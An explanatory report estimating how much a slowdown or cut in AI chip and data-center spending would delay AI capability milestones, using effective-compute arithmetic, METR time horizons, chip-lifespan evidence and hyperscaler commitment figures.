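# How much would reduced AI investment delay AI capability milestones?

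## How does money spent on AI become more capable AI?

Progress in artificial intelligence depends partly on computing power, which costs money. Companies have multiplied their spending on AI chips and data centers since 2023, and the systems they train on those chips have become far more capable. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability therefore depend on assumptions about future spending. A small body of quantitative work estimates how much later AI would reach the same abilities if spending slowed for several years.

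Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. Leading developers have recently quadrupled their computing power every year. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, keeping up that pace would require worldwide spending to more than double every year, and Epoch AI thinks only an economy already transformed by AI could pay for it. If that is right, growth in computing power will probably slow at some point even without a crash or a new law.

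In rough outline, companies buy chips and build data centers to hold them, adding to the chips already running. An AI developer rents or owns some of the total, and uses part of its share to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. This work produces more capable models. A spending cut takes time to affect each step, and its effect can shrink or grow along the way.

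### From spending to working chips

Capital spending here means the money that companies spend in a year on chips, data centers and their power supply. Much of it comes from a handful of large cloud companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks spending by the four biggest: Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts to investors for all of 2026 total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

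These totals somewhat overstate spending on AI. Amazon's $78.7 billion for the quarter, for instance, includes nearly $28 billion outside its cloud business. The rest doesn't all go into chips, either. Google told investors that about 65% of its quarterly investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and 35% to data centers, which last seven to forty years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical data center that draws one gigawatt of power at $38 billion.

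Forecasts for 2027 all predict higher spending, but by very different amounts. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Google expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion, a rise of about 37%. The market research firm TrendForce expects the combined spending of nine American and Chinese cloud companies to grow 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and another 60% in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

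Computing power is harder to count than money, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. Analysts therefore use a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the chip behind the AI boom of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts these as two million H100-equivalents, or two and a half per chip.

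Measured this way, the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Computing power grows faster than spending because price-performance, the computing power bought per dollar, has historically improved by about 30% a year. If spending rises by 84% while price-performance rises by 30%, it buys 1.84 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 times as much computing power, close to the 2.5 that Epoch AI finds in the sales data. Multiplying the two growth factors is the right way to estimate this growth, but the close match is partly luck, since the 84% covers the entire capital budgets of only four companies.

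Chips sold this year join the installed stock, which is all AI chips in working order at a given time, weighted by their computing power. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Fewer were running because chips take time to deliver to data centers and install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation if this takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Because of this lag, a cut in orders would not affect working computing power until some months later.

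The stock of AI computing capacity is still growing very quickly, though slightly more slowly than before. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It tripled in 2025, and the most recent annual figure, from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), is 2.6-fold. These figures come from different methods, so the decline is only modest evidence of a slowdown, but it is consistent with the slower growth in chip sales.

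### From chips to better models

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. The same computing power therefore appears in two sets of accounts, for example as Amazon's capital spending and as Anthropic's rental bill, so adding the two would count it twice.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, based on the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents. OpenAI's computing power thus grew about fourfold a year, though the 2025 total was still only 10–15% of the computing power in operation worldwide. OpenAI has outpaced the chip industry by taking a growing share of its output, which it cannot do forever.

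Spending followed a similar pattern in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But spending is a less reliable measure of computing power than chip counts, because rental prices move with demand. By May, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen around 30% since the start of the year, so a developer's bill can grow faster than its computing power.

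A developer uses its chips for several purposes. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). Experiment compute is used for research runs that look for better methods. R&D compute includes both, plus any computing power that runs AI systems as researchers. The rest is mostly inference compute, which runs finished models for customers and staff. Training compute is the best documented publicly. For the largest language models, it has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, though data on closed models are sparse after early 2025.

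More training compute is only one way to get a better model. Researchers also find better designs, better data and better training methods, so that the same number of calculations yields more. Software efficiency measures this gain relative to a base year, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose a developer trains a model in the base year with 10²⁶ FLOP. Software efficiency in that year is 1 by definition, so effective compute is also 10²⁶. A year later, the developer has 2.5 times as much computing power for training, and its methods are three times as efficient. Effective compute is now 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times as large. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer had gained no computing power, the better methods would still have tripled effective compute.

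That last case is the main reason a spending cut slows progress without stopping it. But less computing power could also slow software progress, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. The formula leaves this out by multiplying its two numbers as if they were independent. How much software progress would slow is among the most disputed questions in the subject.

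Later calculations use the growth rates in the example as a reference case. Each year, computing power grows by a factor of 2.5, software efficiency by a factor of 3 and price-performance by a factor of 1.3. This describes a developer whose share of the world's chips stays the same, so it assumes slower growth than OpenAI or Anthropic has had recently. Capital spending must then grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9 a year, which means that higher spending accounts for most of the growth in computing power and cheaper chips account for the rest.

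### How to tell that a model is more capable

Effective compute describes what goes into a model, so forecasting when AI will be able to do something also requires a measure of what models can do. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the system has a 50% chance of success. Skilled professionals work through a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. The AI system then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human working time, and reads the time horizon from that curve. The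 80% horizon is calculated the same way, but is shorter because it requires a higher chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI itself can work. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Their chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on every one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

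Measured time horizons have risen so fast that METR's test can no longer measure the most capable models precisely. In January 2026 the leader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was released two and a half months after it and scored about 12 hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that score, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to measure it precisely. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

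*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that progress remains exponential on some kinds of work, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task, while the best models a year ago were clearly below it.

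Estimates of the trend vary with the period. Cotra puts it at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025, while Newsroom America reports a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth in a year. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling requires the same amount of effective compute may be wrong about how long the next one will take.

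Some critics think the scale is entirely misleading about real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A delay is the difference between two forecast dates, one with the spending cut and one without, so much of this error cancels if both forecasts overstate the horizon by the same factor. An error in the growth rate would remain, and Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

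A milestone is a defined level of AI capability whose date forecasters try to predict. It can be a point on METR's scale, such as a time horizon of one month, or a description of what AI can do. The best-known description in this literature is the Automated Coder, from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. An Automated Coder is an AI system that can do all the coding at a leading AI developer well enough to replace the entire coding staff. It does not have to be able to choose which research to pursue, where METR's results suggest that AI is weaker. Forecasters care about this milestone because AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so reaching it could speed up later AI progress.

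### Share prices, growth and spending

An AI slump can mean falling share prices, slower growth in spending or a drop in spending. Which of these happens matters a great deal for the supply of chips, as autumn 2026 illustrates.

Technology shares fell hard. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 12% on October 29, its worst day on record, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026, in Fortune). A broader crash in early November erased some $3 trillion, according to *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026), which cites The Guardian.

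The four largest cloud companies hardly changed their spending plans. Their combined guidance for 2026 was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. The companies gave this guidance before the November crash, so it is evidence only of how they responded to the October sell-off.

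Lower share prices affect investment indirectly, by making it more expensive to raise money, and the cloud companies depend on outside money more than they used to. By Fitzgerald's count, the four had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left from their business after capital spending) over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Smaller firms that rent out AI chips are more exposed. Ma reports that their borrowing costs have soared and that they may have to pull back. But large buyers have signed contracts years ahead. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, which would make a sudden stop difficult.

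AI companies can keep adding computing capacity even when their spending grows more slowly or levels off. Ma cites a projection in which Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and then $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Spending growth would drop to about 25% in 2027 and zero after that, but the five companies would still buy $1 trillion worth of chips and buildings every year, and their installed stock would keep growing. A fall in spending would mean fewer dollars for new chips than the year before. Spending had not fallen by the end of October 2026, and it set a record in the third quarter.

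### Three spending scenarios

Three scenarios range from a plateau in spending to a collapse. In the flat-spending scenario, annual capital spending stays at its last level. This is not an extreme assumption, since it is close to the projection Ma cites for the years after 2027. In the halved-spending scenario, annual capital spending drops to half that level and stays there. In the halted-spending scenario, it stops.

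The table shows how much computing power each scenario would buy in the first three years, assuming price-performance keeps improving by 30% a year. The amount bought in the last year before the change is set to 100.

| Scenario | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case (no cut) | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Flat spending | 130 | 169 | 220 |
| Halved spending | 65 | 85 | 110 |
| Halted spending | 0 | 0 | 0 |

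By the third year, halved spending buys slightly more computing power than full spending did before the cut, because chips have become much cheaper. But that is only about a fourteenth of what spending in the reference case buys that year. If spending halts, no new chips are added, and the installed stock shrinks as old ones fail.

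## How is a shortfall in computing power turned into years of delay?

The delay caused by a shortfall in computing power depends on how fast effective compute keeps growing after the cut. A developer whose effective compute grows tenfold a year makes up a tenfold shortfall in one year, but a developer whose effective compute only doubles each year needs more than three years.

The delay can be read off a graph of effective compute over time with two lines, one for a world with a spending cut and one for a world without it. A milestone corresponds to some height on the graph, and its delay is the horizontal distance between the lines at that height. The shortfall on any given day is the vertical distance between them.

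Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) compares two such lines for the value of OpenAI's computing hardware. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth at the time. At its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, the total would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. But larger projects take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI guessed that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, and that OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around 2035 instead. The delay is five years at $1 trillion and shorter for smaller clusters, because lead times lengthen as projects grow.

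### Growth rates add up

Effective compute is a product, and logarithms turn products into sums:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(software efficiency)

Measured in logarithms, the yearly growth of effective compute is therefore the growth of computing power plus the growth of software efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the same sum as a step in its model of METR's time horizon.

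Orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, are a convenient unit for this conversion. In the reference case, computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, which adds 0.40 orders of magnitude, and software efficiency triples, which adds 0.48. Effective compute therefore grows by 0.88 orders of magnitude a year, the same 7.5-fold growth as before.

The reference case is an illustration, and other reasonable choices give faster growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) multiply growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms in *From AGI to ASI*. They round the result, 11.25, down to ten and warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds.

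### A milestone 1,000 times away

A milestone might require 1,000 times today's effective compute, which is an increase of three orders of magnitude. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which it had released about four years earlier. That was an increase of five to six orders of magnitude, so reaching the milestone would take a step at least half as big.

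At 0.88 orders of magnitude a year, the milestone arrives in 3.4 years.

Now suppose growth in computing power falls permanently to 1.3-fold a year. Flat spending would eventually lead to roughly this rate, because the computing power companies buy would grow only as chips got cheaper. Growth in the installed stock would take a while to slow that much, but the calculation treats the slowdown as immediate. Computing power then gains only 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. If software is unaffected, it still gains 0.48, and the milestone arrives in 5.1 years, a delay of about 20 months.

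That may seem short for such a large cut. After 3.4 years, when effective compute in the reference case has grown 1,000-fold, the slower path has reached only about 106 times today's level. It is more than nine times too low. But effective compute on that path still grows 3.9-fold a year (3 × 1.3), and at that rate it takes about 20 months to grow another ninefold. In general:

delay = shortfall on the original arrival date ÷ growth rate on the slower path

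with the shortfall in orders of magnitude and the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

The delay would be shorter if the price of computing power fell faster. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If computing power grew 49% a year under flat spending, the delay would be about 14 months.

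The delay is much longer if software progress slows too. When growth in computing power falls from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate drops to 29% of what it was. If software slows in the same proportion, its efficiency grows only 1.37-fold a year. Together, computing power and software then gain 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and the milestone arrives in 12.0 years, a delay of about eight and a half years.

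So the assumption about software matters more than the size of the cut. If computing power stopped growing entirely but software kept improving at its old pace, the milestone would arrive in 6.3 years, a delay of less than three years. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of computing power would delay the milestone by 3.4 years if that also halved the growth rate of software.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that when growth in computing power slows, software progress slows in proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some support for a strong link between the two, since much of the measured software progress may be a by-product of larger training runs.

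### One-time losses and slower growth

A slump can reduce computing power once, stop its growth for a while or slow its growth permanently. The table shows how many years an example of each would delay milestones at three distances. In every example, software keeps improving threefold a year.

| What happens to computing power | 10 times today's effective compute | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
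|---|---|---|---|
| It halves once, then grows as before | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It stops growing for two years, then grows as before | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| It grows 1.3-fold a year for good | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Losing half of its computing power would delay a developer by about four months. A halving is a loss of 0.30 orders of magnitude, and effective compute, which combines computing power and software progress, grows by 0.88 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 0.30 by 0.88 gives 0.34 years. The delay is the same for near and distant milestones because computing power and software grow as fast after the loss as they did before.

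A two-year stop in the growth of computing power leaves it 6.25 times lower than it would have been (2.5 × 2.5). This delays later milestones by 0.9 years rather than two, because software supplies more than half of the growth in effective compute and keeps improving during the stop. If software stopped too, every milestone not yet reached would be exactly two years late. Once growth resumes at its earlier rate, the delay stays fixed unless developers later buy extra chips to catch up.

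Permanently slower growth is different because the delay keeps increasing. Each further tenfold increase in effective compute takes 1.14 years in the reference case and 1.69 years on the slower path, so it adds between six and seven months to the delay. Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern in their forecasts, where longer time horizons are delayed by more years than shorter ones.

For distant milestones, then, whether growth returns to its old rate matters more than how deep the slump is. A slight but permanent slowdown eventually causes a longer delay than a deep but temporary slump.

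### If software improves tenfold a year

A common estimate is that software efficiency grows threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the growth at roughly three- to fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, based on the growth in time horizons that remains after accounting for training compute, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

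Anson Ho of Epoch AI surveys such estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess is higher partly because it includes post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Most published estimates cover these stages poorly because developers disclose little about how much computing power they spend on them.

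The data are also sparse. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it and measure how quickly the training compute they needed fell. With only a handful of models, this can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

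Misjudging software progress can shift forecasts substantially. Ho cites an earlier forecast by Cotra, which put the median date for artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, at around 2050. That date may have been more than a decade too late because the forecast underestimated software progress.

The next table repeats the calculation for the 1,000-fold milestone with software efficiency growing tenfold a year. The entries are years until the milestone arrives.

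| Scenario | Software grows 3-fold a year | Software grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reference growth in computing power (2.5-fold) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Computing power grows 1.3-fold, software unaffected | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Computing power stops growing, software unaffected | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Computing power grows 1.3-fold, software slows in proportion | 12.0 | 7.5 |

If software progress is unaffected, the slowdown in computing power now causes a delay of six to seven months instead of 20, because computing power contributes a smaller share of total growth. But if software progress slows in proportion, the delay is still more than five years. Faster software progress therefore shortens the delay from a spending cut only if that progress doesn't depend on computing power.

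This comparison fixes the milestone at 1,000 times today's effective compute, but a forecaster may not know how much the milestone requires. Extrapolating a trend in capability to a date is often easier. Suppose the trend puts the milestone 3.4 years away. If software has been improving tenfold a year, effective compute will grow about 62,000-fold in that time, so the milestone must require that much growth. The slowdown then delays the milestone by ten or eleven months if software is unaffected. If software slows in proportion, the delay is eight and a half years regardless of how fast software was improving, because all growth slows to 29% of its old rate and the wait becomes three and a half times as long.

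### The limits of a single number

Nobody knows how much effective compute a milestone such as the Automated Coder requires. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) names two main uncertainties in such forecasts: how to measure software progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

This uncertainty also affects the delay from a permanent slowdown. That delay is 20 months if the milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, 13 months if it requires 100 times, and 26 months if it requires 10,000 times. A one-time halving causes a four-month delay in every case, so a forecaster can be much surer of that figure than of the milestone's date.

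Effective compute also combines skills that improve at different speeds. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. By the end of that period, improvements shared across the industry were worth a 7.5-fold increase in training compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and an 11-fold increase on a set of hard mathematics problems. If that difference persisted and the investment cut did not affect software, slower growth in computing power would delay progress in mathematics less than progress on the broader test.

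The same study gives a reason to doubt that software could improve the most capable models as much as the reference case assumes. Greater training compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the leading models. Better methods mattered more at lower levels of performance, where they let developers match old results with much smaller models. Among the major developers, the training compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold.

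Matching an old result with less compute is easier than achieving a new one. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability but doesn't let a developer go beyond that level with the same compute. An estimate of software progress that includes such gains is too high for forecasting new milestones, so it makes the delay from a spending cut look too short.

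In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects more generally to the single number. If one quantity measures all research ability, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output it gets from a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Running today's models with less computing power raises efficiency, but a milestone may depend on a task that today's models can't do, however many copies are run.

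### What a crash causes and what it reveals

All these delays are causal, meaning that they compare two worlds that differ only in how much computing power developers have, with the milestone equally hard to reach in both. For a forecaster, a crash in AI shares may also be evidence about how hard the milestone is, and these delays don't account for that.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to require 1,000 or 100,000 times today's effective compute. The forecaster puts the chance of a crash at 10% in the easier case and 30% in the harder one, because AI products are more likely to disappoint investors if the milestone is further away. After a crash, computing power grows 1.3-fold a year and software is unaffected.

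After a crash, the forecaster should raise the probability of the harder case from 50% to 75%. If there is no crash, the forecaster should lower it to about 44%. The average forecast is 7.6 years with a crash and 4.4 years without, a gap of 3.2 years. Lower spending causes only 2.5 years of this gap. The other 0.7 years are there because the crash is evidence that the milestone is probably harder to reach, and they would remain even if the crash had no effect on spending.

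A forecast conditional on a crash mixes the two. Suppose someone asks experts when AI will reach a milestone if the bubble bursts. In this example, attributing the whole difference from their usual forecast to lost investment would overstate the effect of that loss by more than a quarter.

The causal part can also be close to zero, since spending can hold up when share prices fall, as it did in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks spending can hold up partly because the big cloud companies' revenues don't depend heavily on the business cycle. He thinks this is less likely now that debt pays for more of the investment.

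How much a forecaster can learn about AI from a crash depends on its cause. If shares fall because interest rates rise, the forecaster learns little. If they fall because customers find that AI can't do the work they bought it for, the milestone is probably further away than it seemed. Shares in chipmakers could also fall because software had improved so much that developers needed fewer chips, in which case the milestone might be closer. A forecaster would learn almost nothing about how hard the milestone is from a law that capped data center construction, so nearly all of the delay added to the forecast would be caused by the cap itself.

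## How long could the chips already installed keep progress going?

If AI spending fell, developers could keep using the chips already installed, and that stock would probably keep growing for a while as earlier orders arrived. The leading developers could also take over chips that other companies use today. This would delay the effect of a spending cut, but the length of the delay depends heavily on how deep the cut is.

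### Why the stock grows when spending doesn't

Capital spending is a flow, measured in dollars a year. The installed stock is what that flow has built up so far:

stock at the end of a year = stock at the start + chips added − chips retired

In the reference case, the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. If it is 100 when spending stops growing, it was 40 a year earlier. Ignoring retirements for now, companies added 60 in that year. If they spend the same amount the next year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much, they add 78, and the stock reaches 178. They add another 101 in the second year and 132 in the third.

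With flat spending, the stock therefore grows by a factor of about 1.8 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Over many years, the factor falls towards 1.3, the yearly improvement in price-performance. Even halved spending adds 39 to the stock in the first year, and the stock grows by a factor of about 1.4 in each of the first three years.

The stock grows this much because most of it is new. When a stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old, so repeating last year's purchases adds a lot to it. If it had been growing 1.5-fold a year, a third of it would be new, and flat spending would add only 43% in the first year. The actual stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power in place at the end of that year was less than a year old.

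The 20-month delay worked out earlier for the 1,000-fold milestone assumed an immediate drop in growth. Under flat spending, growth would fall gradually, and the delay would be about 13 months. This assumes that software progress is unaffected and that a developer's computing power for training grows in step with the world's stock.

After three years of flat spending, the stock is still only about a quarter of what it would have reached in the reference case (411 versus 1,563).

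### How long AI chips last

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one year to eight or more. They differ partly because some count the years until the chip breaks, others until it loses its value in a company's accounts, and others until it becomes too inefficient to be worth running.

The shortest estimates of how long chips physically last rest on thin evidence. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts useful life at one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thought chips under a typical AI workload survive one or two years, and three at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traced the three-year claim to a social media post by an anonymous investor. The post quoted what looks like a paid interview, and experts in such interviews have an incentive to sound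 certain.

Goedecke also collected evidence that chips last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server containing A100s, a chip Nvidia began making in 2020. The most systematic data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the chips survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the chips in the coolest positions of that section had survived, and more than 60% of those in the warmest.

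Titan's chips drew less power than today's, so they may be a poor guide to how long today's will last. SpaceDaily reports that a Meta study of its Llama model found an annual chip failure rate of 9%. If every failure were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, 75% would be left after three years and 57% after six.

A chip doesn't stop working when its book value reaches zero, so its accounting life doesn't determine how long it can be used. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, and a longer period makes each year's profit look better. Amazon lengthened its period from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and Google now uses six. Fortune (2025) reported that Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called stretching the period a common form of fraud. Burry thinks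 two or three years is realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six. If Burry is right, the companies' profits are overstated, which could bring on a spending cut.

How long a chip is worth running depends on whether its operator is short of electricity or money. By Goedecke's figures, Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. An operator short of money should therefore keep its A100s, but one that has money and lacks electricity should replace them, because it will get 2.5 times as much work from the same power.

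Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each chip design to train models that were among the ten largest at the time. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 whose use at the frontier appears to have ended, the median was 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A chip bought two years after its design was released might therefore spend only about two years at the frontier. But these developers could always buy better chips. If spending halted, they would have nothing newer to switch to, and so no reason to stop using the newest chips they had.

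The next table shows the stock after three years under several assumptions about chip life, again starting from 100. In every column, the stock was growing 2.5-fold a year before the change.

| Scenario | No retirements | 9% of chips fail each year | Every chip lasts six years | Every chip lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | 411 | 381 | 406 | 333 |
| Halved spending | 256 | 228 | 250 | 166 |
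| Halted spending | 100 | 75 | 94 | 0 |

Chip life hardly matters under flat spending, because new purchases far exceed the losses. If purchases halt, it can matter more than anything else. If every chip lasted exactly three years, the stock would fall to 90% of its starting level after one year, 64% after two, and zero after three. The failure data make that unlikely. A more plausible bad case is a steady loss of 9% a year, which would remove a quarter of the stock after three years. If software kept improving threefold a year, about three months of software progress would make up for that loss.

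### Orders and buildings on the way

A decision to cut spending takes time to reach the data centers, because companies have equipment half assembled and contracts signed years ahead.

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $145 billion of assets not yet in service, mostly technical infrastructure still under construction or assembly. The figure comes from company filings summarized in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), on the finance site Second Order. Alphabet's capital spending over the first nine months of the year was $132 billion. So if it had stopped ordering that day, it would still have had assets worth more than nine months of capital spending to finish and switch on.

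Signed contracts extend further into the future. The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion in the second quarter, to $811 billion. Three months later they stood at $924 billion. They include agreements that reserve factories' production capacity through 2032. Some of Alphabet's energy contracts run to 2054 and are generally take-or-pay, so Alphabet owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the power.

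How much a company could cut in the next year varies a good deal:

- Alphabet owes $213 billion within twelve months, slightly more than its entire capital budget for 2026.
- Meta's non-cancelable commitments for 2027 come to $121 billion, against planned capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026.
- Amazon has committed only $64 billion to property and equipment in 2027, less than a third of the $220 billion it expects to spend in 2026.

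The companies count different things in these figures. Alphabet includes content licenses and counts some contracts at the maximum they allow, Meta includes rented cloud capacity and virtual-reality hardware, and Amazon leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel. Still, Amazon could probably halve its spending in 2027 without breaking its contracts, while Alphabet would probably have to renegotiate some of its contracts to do the same.

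The pipeline also includes data center leases. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) counts about $1.3 trillion of leases that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have signed but that have not yet started. In February, the rating agency Moody's put the total for the same companies at $662 billion (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's leases start between its 2027 and 2034 fiscal years, and some of Meta's do not start until 2036.

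The $1.3 trillion is a poor guide to future computing power. It is the total rent over terms as long as 30 years, and much of it pays for buildings and electricity. Tenants usually still have to supply the chips. If spending halted, many of these buildings would open without chips, although they would let companies expand faster once spending resumed.

Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) describes the leased data-centre capacity as difficult to shed. Morgan Stanley analysts counted about $3 trillion of commitments that don't yet appear on the balance sheets of seven companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. But Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) notes that the timing is unclear and that companies could in theory renegotiate. The total may also count some hardware twice, once when a cloud company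 orders chips and again when the chipmaker orders the memory for them.

A commitment also depends on the ability of the company that made it to pay. When Reuters compiled its figures, Oracle had $260 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly seven times the lease liabilities already on its balance sheet. It has warned that its customers may not renew or may be unable to pay. Builders and suppliers borrow against such commitments to fund construction, so a default by a large tenant could stop work on sites that looked certain. By contrast, Alphabet would have to step in if some tenants failed, because it has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

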